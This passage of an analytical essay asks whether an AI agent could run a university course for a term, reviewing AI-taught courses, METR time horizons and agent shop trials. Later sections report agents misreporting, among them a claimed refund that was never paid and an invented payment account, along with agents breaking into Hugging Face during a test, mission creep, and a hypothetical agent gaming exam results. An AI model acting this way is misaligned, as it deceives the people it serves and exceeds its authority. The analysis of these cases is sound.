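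The closest match is probably Introduction to Cloud Computing, a graduate course at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (Simmhan and Kulkarni, 2025) describes how an AI "Instructor Agent" served as the course's primary instructor in the term that began in August 2025. Simmhan was the human instructor, and Kulkarni was a teaching assistant. The 17 students ranged from senior undergraduates to PhD students.

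Despite its name, the Instructor Agent was a chatbot. It replied when students wrote to it and kept their chats for a week, but it could not run code or check its own facts. It ran in Microsoft's Copilot on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and students could later switch to GPT-5. Both models are now more than a year old.

Simmhan planned the term himself, in conversations with Copilot and Google's Gemini. Staff then set up the Instructor Agent again each week. Some instructions stayed the same all term, such as keeping to the course and putting accuracy ahead of agreeing with the student. The weekly instructions listed the subtopics, what students should be able to do with each one, and which topics came before and after. Simmhan and Kulkarni do not say how many hours this took.

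Each class lasted 90 minutes, met in person and had four parts:

- Simmhan introduced the topic.
- Each student chatted with the Instructor Agent on a laptop, at their own pace, and could ask it for ungraded quizzes.
- Students discussed the topic in groups of four and wrote multiple-choice questions about it.
- Simmhan answered whatever questions were left.

Students had two of these classes a week, plus a hands-on session run by teaching assistants. Every two to four weeks, they took a supervised quiz without AI.

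The Instructor Agent therefore did most of the explaining, in a separate conversation with each student, but never led the class. Simmhan also supplied slides, because the agent's diagrams were slow to appear and often incomplete or wrong. The agent sometimes gave students links to web pages that did not exist.

Students did the chatting in class because an earlier experiment had gone badly. Simmhan and Kulkarni report that students resisted having to study a topic before the class on it. A substitute might easily repeat this mistake, since last year's syllabus may not mention it.

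### What the chats showed

After each class, students submitted their chats, and another AI model, GPT-4o mini, scored them on three measures. Topic coverage is the share of the week's subtopics that the student engaged with. Topic depth runs from 0, for a brief mention, to 3, for a thorough examination. Turn length is the number of words in a student's messages. The results so far compare two topics from early in the course, each covered in three classes.

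| Median result | First topic (20 subtopics) | Second topic (21 subtopics) |
|---|---|---|
| Topic coverage | 52.5% | 31.0% |
| Topic depth | 1.33 | 2.06 |
| Turn length | 48.2 words | 54.4 words |

Simmhan and Kulkarni interpret this as a shift from broad exploration to deeper, more focused inquiry. But students could also have raised their average depth score just by dropping subtopics they would otherwise have mentioned briefly. The score must be an average over only the subtopics that a student raised, because if it included the rest as zeros, a student who covered 31% of the subtopics could not average more than 0.93.

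Multiplying the number of subtopics by coverage and depth gives a rough total for each topic:

> First topic: 20 × 0.525 × 1.33 ≈ 14.0
>
> Second topic: 21 × 0.31 × 2.06 ≈ 13.4

The two totals are almost the same, though multiplying medians gives only approximate totals. Students may have explored about as much as before, but across six or seven subtopics instead of ten or eleven.

Without lectures to set the pace, the 17 students had to pace themselves. They told the staff that they did not know how deeply to go into each subtopic, and they often spent so long on the first ones that they had no time for the last. They also worried about the graded quizzes because there was no longer a lecture that everyone had heard. Simmhan eased some of this worry with short quizzes at the end of class.

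Simmhan received a summary of the whole class's scores, which he could use to decide what to cover in his next introduction or question session. The AI therefore did some of the work of tracking how students were doing, but Simmhan was still the one who adapted the teaching. An agent in the standard case could use the same kind of summary to change its own plan, and it would be useful to test this.

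This first report has no quiz results or comparison class, so it cannot show whether students learned more or less than they would have from Simmhan's lectures. Simmhan and Kulkarni acknowledge that engagement does not guarantee learning. They also think the approach suits subjects with plenty of public material, which helps explain why they chose cloud computing. Introductory statistics also has plenty of public material.

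### Degrees taught by avatars

San Francisco Bay University (SFBU), a private non-profit university in California, has built a whole degree around AI teaching. Its online master's in business, MBA Pro+, costs $10,000, and its first students were due to start on 1 September 2026. Ethier (2026), in *$10K For An MBA?*, reports that AI avatars of faculty members teach students in one-on-one conversations. In one exercise, the student learns a framework for negotiating and then asks an avatar boss for a pay rise, with immediate feedback and the chance to try again.

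The university's president, Nick Ladany, told Ethier that human faculty would become mentors to 20 to 50 students each. San Francisco Bay University's advertisement for a marketing lecturer, *Adjunct Faculty*, lists more duties. The lecturer reviews the AI's assessments of students every day, checks and enters the final grades, runs two optional one-hour sessions a week, and follows up with students who are stuck or unhappy with the avatar's answers. According to the Turkish newspaper Hürriyet, AI marks the exams and the lecturer responsible for the course then confirms the result.

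The lecturer must also keep training and tuning the avatar, which is not allowed in the standard case. The preparation was even further from short notice, as the degree took three years to develop. San Francisco Bay University (2026) reports more than 16,000 hours of design work. That is over 1,300 hours for each of the 12 courses, nearly nine times what the human substitute would spend on the statistics course in a whole term. Some of those hours presumably went into software that all the courses share, so another course might need far fewer. Hürriyet reports a cost of about $2 million.

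The design also avoids some of the hardest parts of teaching a class. Students work at their own pace, so no class can fall behind, and the avatar talks to one student at a time, so it never has to weigh that student's needs against those of the other 39. This may suit people with jobs, but even excellent results would be weak evidence that the AI could improvise in front of a group. SFBU does not appear to have published any results on learning yet.

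The London School of Innovation, a new postgraduate institution, divides the work in a similar way. Times Higher Education's *Degree-awarding powers for new provider with AI-taught courses* (2026) reports that England's regulator gave the school the power to award degrees in March 2026, and that the school planned to admit its first students in June. An AI tutor leads each student through the material and ends each module with a "Socratic dialogue". AI marks the practice assignments, and academics mark the work that counts toward grades. Students can ask at any time to meet the human module leader.

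The London School of Innovation may leave more of the planning to AI than SFBU does. It says it uses over 150 specialised AI agents, some of them for course design. It also says that the regulator's assessment took several years and included a panel of senior academics. This is better evidence than a press release, but the panel was judging an institution with human markers, personal tutors and a student support team, not what the AI tutor could do alone. The school plans to add live lecturers in its second year.

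Harvard Business School has given AI a smaller part in teaching. *Harvard’s $699 startup bootcamp has professors who never sleep* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes avatars of seven professors that founders can use to rehearse sales calls and board meetings. Hürriyet adds that the real professors still teach live every week.

One research system lets AI do more of the planning. In *Agentic University*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a set of agents that plan a programme of study, teach it, assess the learner and use the results to revise the rest of the programme. Users gained an average of 12.19 points on a 50-point scale, while a comparison group gained 5.61. The system plans for a single learner, so it doesn't have to balance the needs of a whole class, and the learner approves each change of path.

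### When students objected

Matt Cobabe, who teaches introductory managerial accounting at Miami University in Ohio, built a chatbot that simulated a fictional company's data. He wanted it to do the data analysis so that students could concentrate on accounting. The Miami Student's *Miami University professor alters course after backlash about AI chatbot* (2026) reports that students in every section of the course raised concerns. One said he could get a perfect score on an assignment without learning anything, because the chatbot would complete it for him.

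Bastani and colleagues measured the same problem in their trial in Turkey. The evidence from Miami is only what students said, but it shows that complaints can reveal the problem in a real course even when scores look excellent.

Cobabe's department then worked with him to change the course. He replaced the chatbot assignments with printed-style packets of exercises, and the student who had complained called the difference "day and night". He kept a second chatbot, "Explain it Back", in which the student explains a problem and the AI asks follow-up questions. Another student said it worked. It was useful only if students did the thinking themselves, which the first chatbot had let them leave to the AI.

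All this had happened by 17 September, early in the academic year. An agent in Cobabe's position could probably have written new assignments faster than he did, but it would first have had to realise that a gradebook full of perfect scores was a sign of a problem. If the department had redesigned the agent's assignments, that would have counted as an intervention, although Cobabe needed his colleagues' help too.

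The business school at Western University in Ontario is reviewing an AI tutor used in one course after students raised concerns about its cost and reliability, according to CP24's *Western University business school reviewing use of AI tutor by professors* (2026). Students at the University of Staffordshire in England reportedly objected in 2025 to being taught by AI.

Complaints are weak evidence about learning, since students may object to the price or to getting a machine when they expected a person. But the agent in the standard case would have to deal with that disappointment, because its 40 statistics students signed up for a professor and would find out on Monday that they had an AI. SFBU's students, by contrast, choose an AI-taught degree and pay a low price for it.

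Maestro University, a for-profit American university, may have handed over more of its teaching to AI than any of these. Maestro says each student has a personal AI tutor, with conversations and projects in place of lectures and tests. New America's *The AI College* (2026) describes a college that replaced its instructors with a chatbot, and reports policy failures, potential legal violations and widespread frustration among students. The frustration suggests something important was missing, though a college can have bad policies whether people or AI do the teaching.

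The Week's *Alpha School replaces teachers with AI. Is the future of education here?* reports that pupils at Alpha School, a chain of American private schools, spend about two hours a day on academic lessons with an AI tutor. The adults in the classroom, called guides, do not manage grades or the curriculum. The school instead relies on software, much of it developed by Trilogy, a company run by the school's main investor.

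According to the Los Angeles Times' *No homework, textbooks or teachers* (2026), Alpha says it has used its model for more than a decade and its pupils can learn twice as much as their peers. Its fees can exceed $75,000 a year. Families who can pay that differ from other families in many ways, so the comparison may be weak evidence of the software's effect. Education experts told the newspaper that AI teaching has not yet been tested enough. Even if Alpha's claim is right, the result took years of development, and adults are still present in the classroom.

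### A forum, a strike and a set of recordings

Some older cases are useful because they isolate one part of the professor's job. In 2016 Georgia Tech introduced Jill Watson, a program that answered students' questions on the forum of an online course in AI. It worked alongside human teaching assistants, who could take the questions it couldn't answer. A forum is an easy place to start because many questions are routine and nobody expects a reply within seconds.

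Georgia State University also began using chatbots in 2016, first to guide applicants through admissions and later in a large course on American government. The course chatbot texted students to congratulate them on a test or to urge them to come to class if they had been skipping it. The Star's *Your professor is also getting help from AI* reports, from the university's own figures, that final grades were 7 points higher, out of 100, in the sections that had the chatbot, and 11 points higher for students who were the first in their family to attend college. Sections can differ for other reasons, but the result suggests that some of a lecturer's useful work is getting students to come to class, and the agent could write 40 such messages every morning.

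The same article gives a small example of AI failing with a group. Emory University's nursing school uses Hal, a $135,000 talking robot that plays a patient. If several students talk at once, Hal may join in when nobody has spoken to it, and the staff member in charge has to tell it to "listen for a minute". In the standard case, each of those instructions would be an intervention. The article dates from 2024, and newer voice systems may do better.

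When teaching assistants at Boston University went on strike in 2024, the university reportedly suggested that AI tools could help cover for them. This is one of the few cases in which AI would have had to take over people's work on short notice. The suggestion shows what administrators thought AI might be able to do, but it isn't evidence of how well AI did it. The professors were also still available to explain what the assistants used to do, and the agent doesn't have that help in the standard case.

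At Concordia University in Montreal, a course reportedly ran on the recorded lectures of a professor who had died. The recordings could still explain the subject as well as when the professor made them, but they could not respond to anything, so the lectures involved no improvisation. The standard case should therefore measure more than whether an agent can deliver 15 weeks of clear lectures, since a video can do that too.

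The Teaching Professor's article on the dead professor lists routine administrative tasks that a professor could keep doing after death, including organising online groups and updating test questions from the publisher. But someone had to decide in advance what the groups were for and which questions suited the course.

Changing recordings can also make them worse. Arizona State University tried ASU Atomic, a platform that uses AI to cut professors' recorded lectures into short lessons, which do not count towards a degree. In *ASU faculty speak out against school's AI learning platform*, literature professor Christopher Hanlon says he asked the platform for a lesson on literary criticism and was surprised to see himself in it. The lesson lasted just over a minute and combined clips of him with other professors' work. He thought nobody trying to learn the subject would understand it. An agent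 with last year's recordings might do better to play them whole and focus on answering questions afterwards.

### The instructor of record

Each university course normally has an instructor of record, the person the university holds formally responsible for the course and its grades. The instructor of record can delegate work, even leaving all the marking to teaching assistants, but still has to answer for the marks.

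In July 2024, California enacted a law that requires human faculty to teach courses at its community colleges, which are public colleges that mainly offer two-year programmes. According to The Star, the bill's sponsor said that professors could still use AI to develop courses, tutor students and grade. A college could not hand a course over to the agent outright, but on the sponsor's reading it might be able to run something close to the standard case with a human lecturer formally in charge.

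Elsewhere, the head of department could act as instructor of record. If the head signs the agent's final grades without changing them, the signature is a formality and should not count as an intervention. If the head re-marks ten exams and changes four grades, those four changes should count as interventions.

SFBU's daily checks are harder to classify. Lecturers are doing an important part of the teaching if they catch a serious mistake each morning, but they add nothing if they approve every recommendation the AI makes. The university could settle the question by publishing how often its lecturers overrule the AI.

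### Who did each duty

The table uses the six duties from the standard case. Where it is unclear from the published accounts who performed a duty, the entry is inferred from how the course worked. The Miami row describes the course before the complaints. The table omits Maestro and Alpha School because it is unclear from the accounts of them who handled several of the duties.

| Case | Plan the term | Lecture | Lead discussion | Answer questions | Set and mark graded work | Handle exceptions |
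|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangalore | Human, with AI help | Mostly AI, in separate chats | Students in groups, then human | AI, then human | Human | Human |
| SFBU | Human | AI | AI, one student at a time, with optional human sessions | AI, then human | AI recommends, human decides | Human |
| London School of Innovation | Human and AI | AI | AI, one student at a time | AI, or human on request | Human | Human |
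| Miami | Human | Human | Human | Human and AI | Human, with AI-based assignments | Human |
| Georgia Tech | Human | Human | Human | AI and human | Human | Human |
| Concordia | Human | Recordings | Human, if anyone | Human | Human | Human |

AI has taken over lecturing in three of the six courses and answering some of the questions in five. It did not award final grades or handle exceptions without a person in any of the six, and it never led a whole-class discussion.

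These gaps have more than one explanation. Universities have reasons to keep people in charge of grades and appeals even if AI could handle them well, because students, regulators and accreditors expect a person to be responsible. So the human entries in those columns are poor evidence that AI would fail. No comparable rule seems to stop AI from leading a class discussion. The AI-taught courses instead gave each student a separate conversation, perhaps because it suited the students or because the designers doubted that the AI could manage a group.

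## Keeping a course running for fifteen weeks

Staff kept the courses described above running from week to week. In the standard case, the agent has to keep its own promises and catch its own mistakes for 15 weeks. The closest measurements come from software tasks that take people hours or days, and from a few agents that ran small businesses.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals first attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which falls from near 100% success on short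 tasks towards zero on long ones. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A horizon measures a task's difficulty, and the agent usually finishes much faster than a person would. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelance contractor who doesn't know the project. That comparison suits the standard case because the human substitute is also new to the course.

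The tasks themselves are much less like teaching, since most involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task, and METR now expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

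Horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, though *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. METR (2026) estimated that only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more.

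On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in METR's new task set are estimates, so "a working week" is a rough figure.

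Even the older horizons depend heavily on the human completion times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could be 7 hours or 37.

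The update also included tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 came close, while every model had fallen clearly short a year earlier. Setting an exam also involves designing an evaluation, though of a much more familiar kind.

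### The half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to extend these results to longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's early data fitted a model in which an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. The chance of success is then:

> success = 2^(−t/T)

Here t is the length of the task and T is the agent's 50% horizon. The chance of success halves with each additional T in task length, as in radioactive decay. Ord suggests this is because longer tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task.

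The standard case assumes 150 hours of work. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, the model gives:

> 2^(−150/16) = 2^(−9.375) ≈ 0.0015, or 0.15%

With a horizon of 40 hours, a full working week, the chance rises to 7.4%. Either way, the agent would almost certainly fail if the course were a single task of this kind.

The model also predicts success on shorter tasks. At 80% success, t = 0.322 × T, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours should have an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives about 4 hours for Mythos Preview. In the 2025 METR paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the model implies about three times.

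Success also falls more slowly with task length than the model predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under the model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so if typical lengths were three and six hours, the agents should have completed 21% of the longer tasks.

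Ord has changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his newer conclusion that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life". The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far. Later analyses add a shape parameter, κ, to the formula:

> success = 2^(−(t/T)^κ)

This is the half-life model when κ is 1, but when κ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The paper cites an analysis by Hamilton that puts κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for humans. A curve through Mythos Preview's two horizons, 80% success at 4 hours and 50% at 16, has a κ of about 0.82.

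METR's own S-shaped curve can pass through the same two points, where it simplifies to 1 ÷ (1 + t/T). The curves then give very different answers for the course:

| Curve, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours | Success on a 150-hour task |
|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 0.15% |
| Falling failure rate, κ = 0.82 | 1.3% |
| METR's S-shaped curve | 9.6% |

The last two agree exactly at 4 and 16 hours but differ by a factor of seven at 150 hours. Measurements on tasks of a day or two therefore can't show which is right for a term, and the 0.15% figure comes mostly from the formula.

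It is also unclear whether the failure rate falls within a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent never fails at some tasks and fails at a constant rate at others. Among the longest tasks, most of its successes will come from those it never fails, so the combined curve will flatten even though the failure rate within each task stays constant. Researchers need to watch repeated runs to tell this effect from a failure rate that falls within a task.

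*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in agents making decisions for businesses, with a failure rate that rises as a run continues. An agent like that might teach well for six weeks and then start losing track of what it had promised, so doing well early in the term would be only weak evidence that it could finish the course.

### Repairing a bad week

Even with the human value of κ, 0.37, the formula implies that a person with a 16-hour horizon would succeed at only about 20% of 150-hour tasks. Lecturers finish far more of their courses than that, which suggests that a course shouldn't count as one task.

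METR's definition supports this, because it counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since the problems can be split among many people. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A course is somewhere in between, since 40 scripts can be split among 40 markers, but deciding in week 8 what to cut requires knowing what happened in weeks 1 to 7.

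More importantly, a lecturer can usually repair a mistake. If Monday's explanation of confidence intervals was muddled, she can explain it again on Wednesday. The half-life model can include this by treating each week as a separate 10-hour task. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon:

- The chance that a week goes well is 2^(−10/16), or about 0.648, so the chance that it fails is 0.352.
- If the agent puts right 90% of failed weeks, the chance of a failure that it never repairs is 0.352 × 0.1, or 0.035.
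- The chance of 15 weeks without such a failure is (1 − 0.035)^15, or about 58%.

The agent is no more capable than before, but its chance of success has risen from 0.15% to 58%. Splitting the term into weeks makes no difference on its own, because without repairs the chance is still 0.15%.

The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions. The three-hour horizon is roughly what OpenAI's figures suggest for its own research tasks, which are messier than METR's.

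| 50% horizon | No repairs | 50% repaired | 90% repaired | 99% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | Almost 0% | 0.01% | 24% | 87% |
| 16 hours | 0.15% | 5.5% | 58% | 95% |
| 40 hours | 7.4% | 29% | 79% | 98% |

An agent with a three-hour horizon that repairs 99% of its bad weeks does better than one with a 40-hour horizon that repairs 90%. The repair rate therefore deserves at least as much attention as the horizon. However, nobody seems to have measured it for a course, and the 90% is an assumption.

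The 90% figure may be optimistic. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, two-thirds of its failures were on tasks it never got right, so trying again could have fixed at most the other third. Newer models can do many tasks that GPT-5 could not, but there are presumably other tasks that they always fail.

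A course also gives the agent feedback it can use to repair its mistakes. Students may email to say that the slides contradict the textbook, or a quiz may show that half of them misunderstood. The agent can then fix an error it would never have found alone. Human teachers rely on the same feedback, so it shouldn't count as an intervention unless someone else does the repair, such as a head of department who has to rewrite the slides.

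The calculation also assumes that weeks fail independently, but one mistaken note could spoil several weeks in a row. Such clustering could also leave more terms with no failures, so its effect on the total is unclear.

Naam, who has compared company data with METR's results, thinks the benchmark makes AI look much better at real work than it is. He estimates that agents have an 80% horizon of about nine minutes on real tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Experts at AI companies assigned these research tasks, and answering a question about a late assignment is surely easier. Still, email exchanges that take a person 16 minutes are common in a course, and a lecturer who mishandled one in five would have problems throughout the term.

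### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Some errors do harm that a later correction can't undo. If the agent submits the wrong final grade, a student may lose a scholarship before anyone notices. If it emails the whole class a spreadsheet showing who has a disability allowance, it can ask everyone to delete the file, but students who have read it will still know.

Lasting errors need a separate calculation without a repair rate. If the chance of a lasting error is 1% each week, the chance of at least one in 15 weeks is 1 − 0.99^15, or about 14%. To keep the total below 1%, the weekly chance must be below about 0.07%. Time horizons are of little use for estimating risks this small. METR does not report them at 99% success because it would need many more tasks and the results would be sensitive to any broken ones.

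ShellBench, a recent test of AI agents on everyday tasks, is closer to the clerical work of running a course. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes a simulated environment with emails, calendars, spreadsheets, chats, outdated information and phishing attempts. A lecturer's inbox contains most of these. Agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of attempts. In a task about handing over a laptop, they failed to recognise and conceal a confidential access token 18.6% of the time.

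About 10% of the attempts that produced the correct result still broke a safety requirement. Similarly, an agent could correctly answer a student's question about her mark but copy three classmates on the reply. Checking only whether the answer was correct would miss the problem.

The testers also ran each task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, but it succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. Consistency is especially important in a course because students talk to each other, and they will find out if the agent grants one of them an extension and refuses another with the same excuse.

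The failure rates come from deliberately difficult tasks, and a department could give the agent software that prevents some errors, such as a mail system that blocks messages sending grades to a group. The human substitute also makes mistakes with student records, probably at a rate below 18.6%, but comparing the two requires her actual rate.

### Agents that ran a shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The trial, Project Vend, is similar to teaching a course because the agent had to deal with the same people every day, and they soon learned how it behaved. The agent found suppliers, set prices and answered customers' messages, while people did the physical work.

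The shop lost money. According to Anthropic's account, the agent told customers to pay into an account it had invented, and it sold metal cubes for less than they cost. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. When one of them pointed out the problem, the agent said it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

The discounts are a worrying precedent for late work. An agent trained to be helpful may agree every time a student asks nicely for two more days, because the student's reason is specific and fairness to the other 39 is abstract. It could write down a strict policy in week 4, as it should, and still be making exceptions by week 5.

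Anthropic's second phase, reported in December 2025, used newer Claude models, better record-keeping tools and a second AI as chief executive. Bad weeks became rarer and the number of discounts fell by about 80%. But the AI chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic concluded that procedures helped more, such as requiring the agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. For the course, this suggests that a fixed form for extension requests might work better than a second agent acting as a stern head of department.

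The Wall Street Journal hosted another version in its newsroom. Reporters talked the agent into giving its stock away, one of them used forged board documents to get around its AI boss, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Journalists trying to break a system are more determined than most customers, but students with a grade at stake may be just as determined, and they could easily forge a doctor's note.

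Vending-Bench moves the shop into a simulation so that researchers can repeat the test. Backlund and Petersson (2025), of Andon Labs, gave each model a simulated vending machine, $500 and a daily fee of $2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. Results varied widely between runs. Every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery date or forgot an order and then never recovered. In one of these, Claude treated the business as closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime.

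Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and the point at which a model's context filled up, so running out of memory does not seem to explain them. The models often made a small mistake about what had happened and then acted on it for the rest of the run. Longer contexts and better notes may not prevent this. A better defence would be to check the facts regularly, for instance by comparing the agent's list of extensions with the emails that granted them.

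Newer models do much better. In a later version that simulates a year and starts with the same $500, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026, ahead of about $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro the previous November. This is good evidence that agents can now pursue one goal through a long run. But the designers reported that Opus 4.6 told a customer it had sent her a refund and then kept the money. The equivalent in the course would be telling a student that her exam had been re-marked when it had not.

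The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis, which had taken people a mean of 29 hours and a median of 11.5. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. It often failed because its files were corrupted, incomplete or poor in quality. That was in October 2025, and agents have improved so much since then that the result is a poor guide to their present ability. Mistakes also matter more in these projects than in a course, because the client sees only the finished work and the agent has no following week in which to fix it.

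### Agents that exceeded their authority

Some agents have also done things that nobody authorised. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* refers to several high-profile hacking incidents by autonomous agents in 2026. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

An agent running a course could exceed its authority without breaking into anything, because it would already have access to the gradebook, the exam and the students' records. It might also know that the university will judge it by the exam results. It could raise those results by teaching better, setting an easier exam or using the last class to hint at the questions. Human teachers have the same temptation, but they risk their careers if they give in to it.

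Overreach can be more innocent than this. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a November review of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, thezvi describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, which commonly leads to mission creep. The review is one blogger's summary of mostly informal reports. If a student asked such an agent to check one mark, it might find an inconsistency in the marking guide and change the marks of the whole class. The new marks might be fairer, but the students wouldn't know why their grades had changed, and the agent would have had no permission to change them.

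The university can limit the damage by having the agent draft grade changes, delaying them for a day before they take effect, and recording each one so that it can be reversed. This would make some lasting errors repairable. It would not help with leaked records, so it is safer to give the agent only the records it needs. For example, a statistics lecturer needs to know that a student gets extra time in exams, but rarely why.

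## What a pass or a failure would show about general intelligence

If the agent completes all 15 weeks and the course goes about as well as it would have under the human substitute, the university would know that an AI can run this course. It would be less clear whether the AI has general intelligence, because a system without it might also have passed.

### The test as evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports a hypothesis. It is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same result if the hypothesis is false. Here the hypothesis is that the agent has general intelligence, and the alternative is that it is a narrow system whose developers prepared it well for teaching. Anyone who had an opinion before the test can update it as follows:

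> odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The pass rates in this section are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose someone gives the agent a 20% chance of being general, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that the developers have known for a year that the test will be a statistics course, and that the term goes smoothly. If a general system would pass 80% of the time under these conditions and a narrow one 40%, the likelihood ratio is 2. A pass then raises the odds to 2 to 4, or a probability of about 33%.

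Now suppose the testers reveal the subject only on the Friday and disrupt the term, for instance by moving the midterm or adding ten students from a cancelled class. A general system might pass a little less often, say 70% of the time, but a narrow one might pass only 7%. The likelihood ratio is then 10, and a pass raises the probability that the system is general to 71%.

| | Announced, smooth course | Unannounced, disrupted course |
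|---|---|---|
| General system passes | 80% | 70% |
| Narrow system passes | 40% | 7% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 2 | 10 |
| Probability of generality after a pass | 33% | 71% |
| Likelihood ratio of a failure | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Probability of generality after a failure | 7.7% | 7.5% |

A failure is almost equally strong evidence against general intelligence in both versions of the test. The disruptions make both narrow and general systems fail more often, and the two changes happen to cancel out. A pass, however, is much stronger evidence of general intelligence in the harder version.

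The narrow system's pass rate matters most. If it fell from 7% to 3.5%, a pass in the disrupted course would raise the probability that the system is general to 83%. If the general system's pass rate rose from 70% to 100% instead, a pass would raise that probability to 78%.

A pass is neither necessary nor sufficient for general intelligence, because a general system could fail and a narrow one could pass. It is still useful to ask how often each would happen.

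No result would change some people's minds. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because developers would need to model systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. Someone certain of this starts with odds of zero, which stay at zero when multiplied by ten. Even if the AI taught a perfect term, they would have to explain it in some other way.

### From one performance to wider competence

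If a colleague runs a statistics course well, people reasonably assume that she could also chair a meeting or learn new software. Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, warns against assuming the same about machines. He distinguishes performance on a particular task from the wider competence that people who do it well usually have. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) gives his example of a photo of people playing frisbee in a park. A person who can say what is in the photo also knows a lot about weather, people and games, but a program that labels it correctly may not.

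The assumption works for people partly because someone who is good at one mental task tends to be good at others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that *g*, the factor behind this pattern, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores across a set of mental tests and strongly predicts performance at work. But those correlations come from comparing people. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories, which would be a very strange profile for a person.

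Introductory statistics makes the problem worse because it is so familiar to AI models. An agent might teach it well and still struggle with a course on a local museum's archives. If a narrow system can rely on familiar material for most of the term, its pass rate will be closer to 40% than to 7%.

Brooks nevertheless proposes jobs as tests, and expects success at them to "guarantee a more general competence" than the Turing test requires. This is consistent with his warning because a long job contains many different performances. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that AI systems meet a long tail of special cases unless someone carefully limits where they operate. Human drivers cope with tornadoes and windblown plastic bags with abilities that have nothing to do with driving. Similarly, a lecturer may have to decide what to do when a fire alarm interrupts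 the midterm. Each time the agent handles an event that nobody prepared it for, it becomes less likely that narrow skills explain its success.

In the same essay, Brooks claims that language models cannot reason at all. That claim is hard to defend given newer results, such as GPT-6 Astra's success in learning unfamiliar games. His warning does not depend on the claim, though, because a system could reason well about games and still be unable to run a course.

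Brooks also warns that people often help AI systems without anyone noticing. He says driverless cars in San Francisco needed help from remote staff every couple of minutes. At one company's checkout-free supermarkets, remote workers spent an hour or more per customer watching video to work out what was in the basket. Testers could detect this kind of help by recording every intervention.

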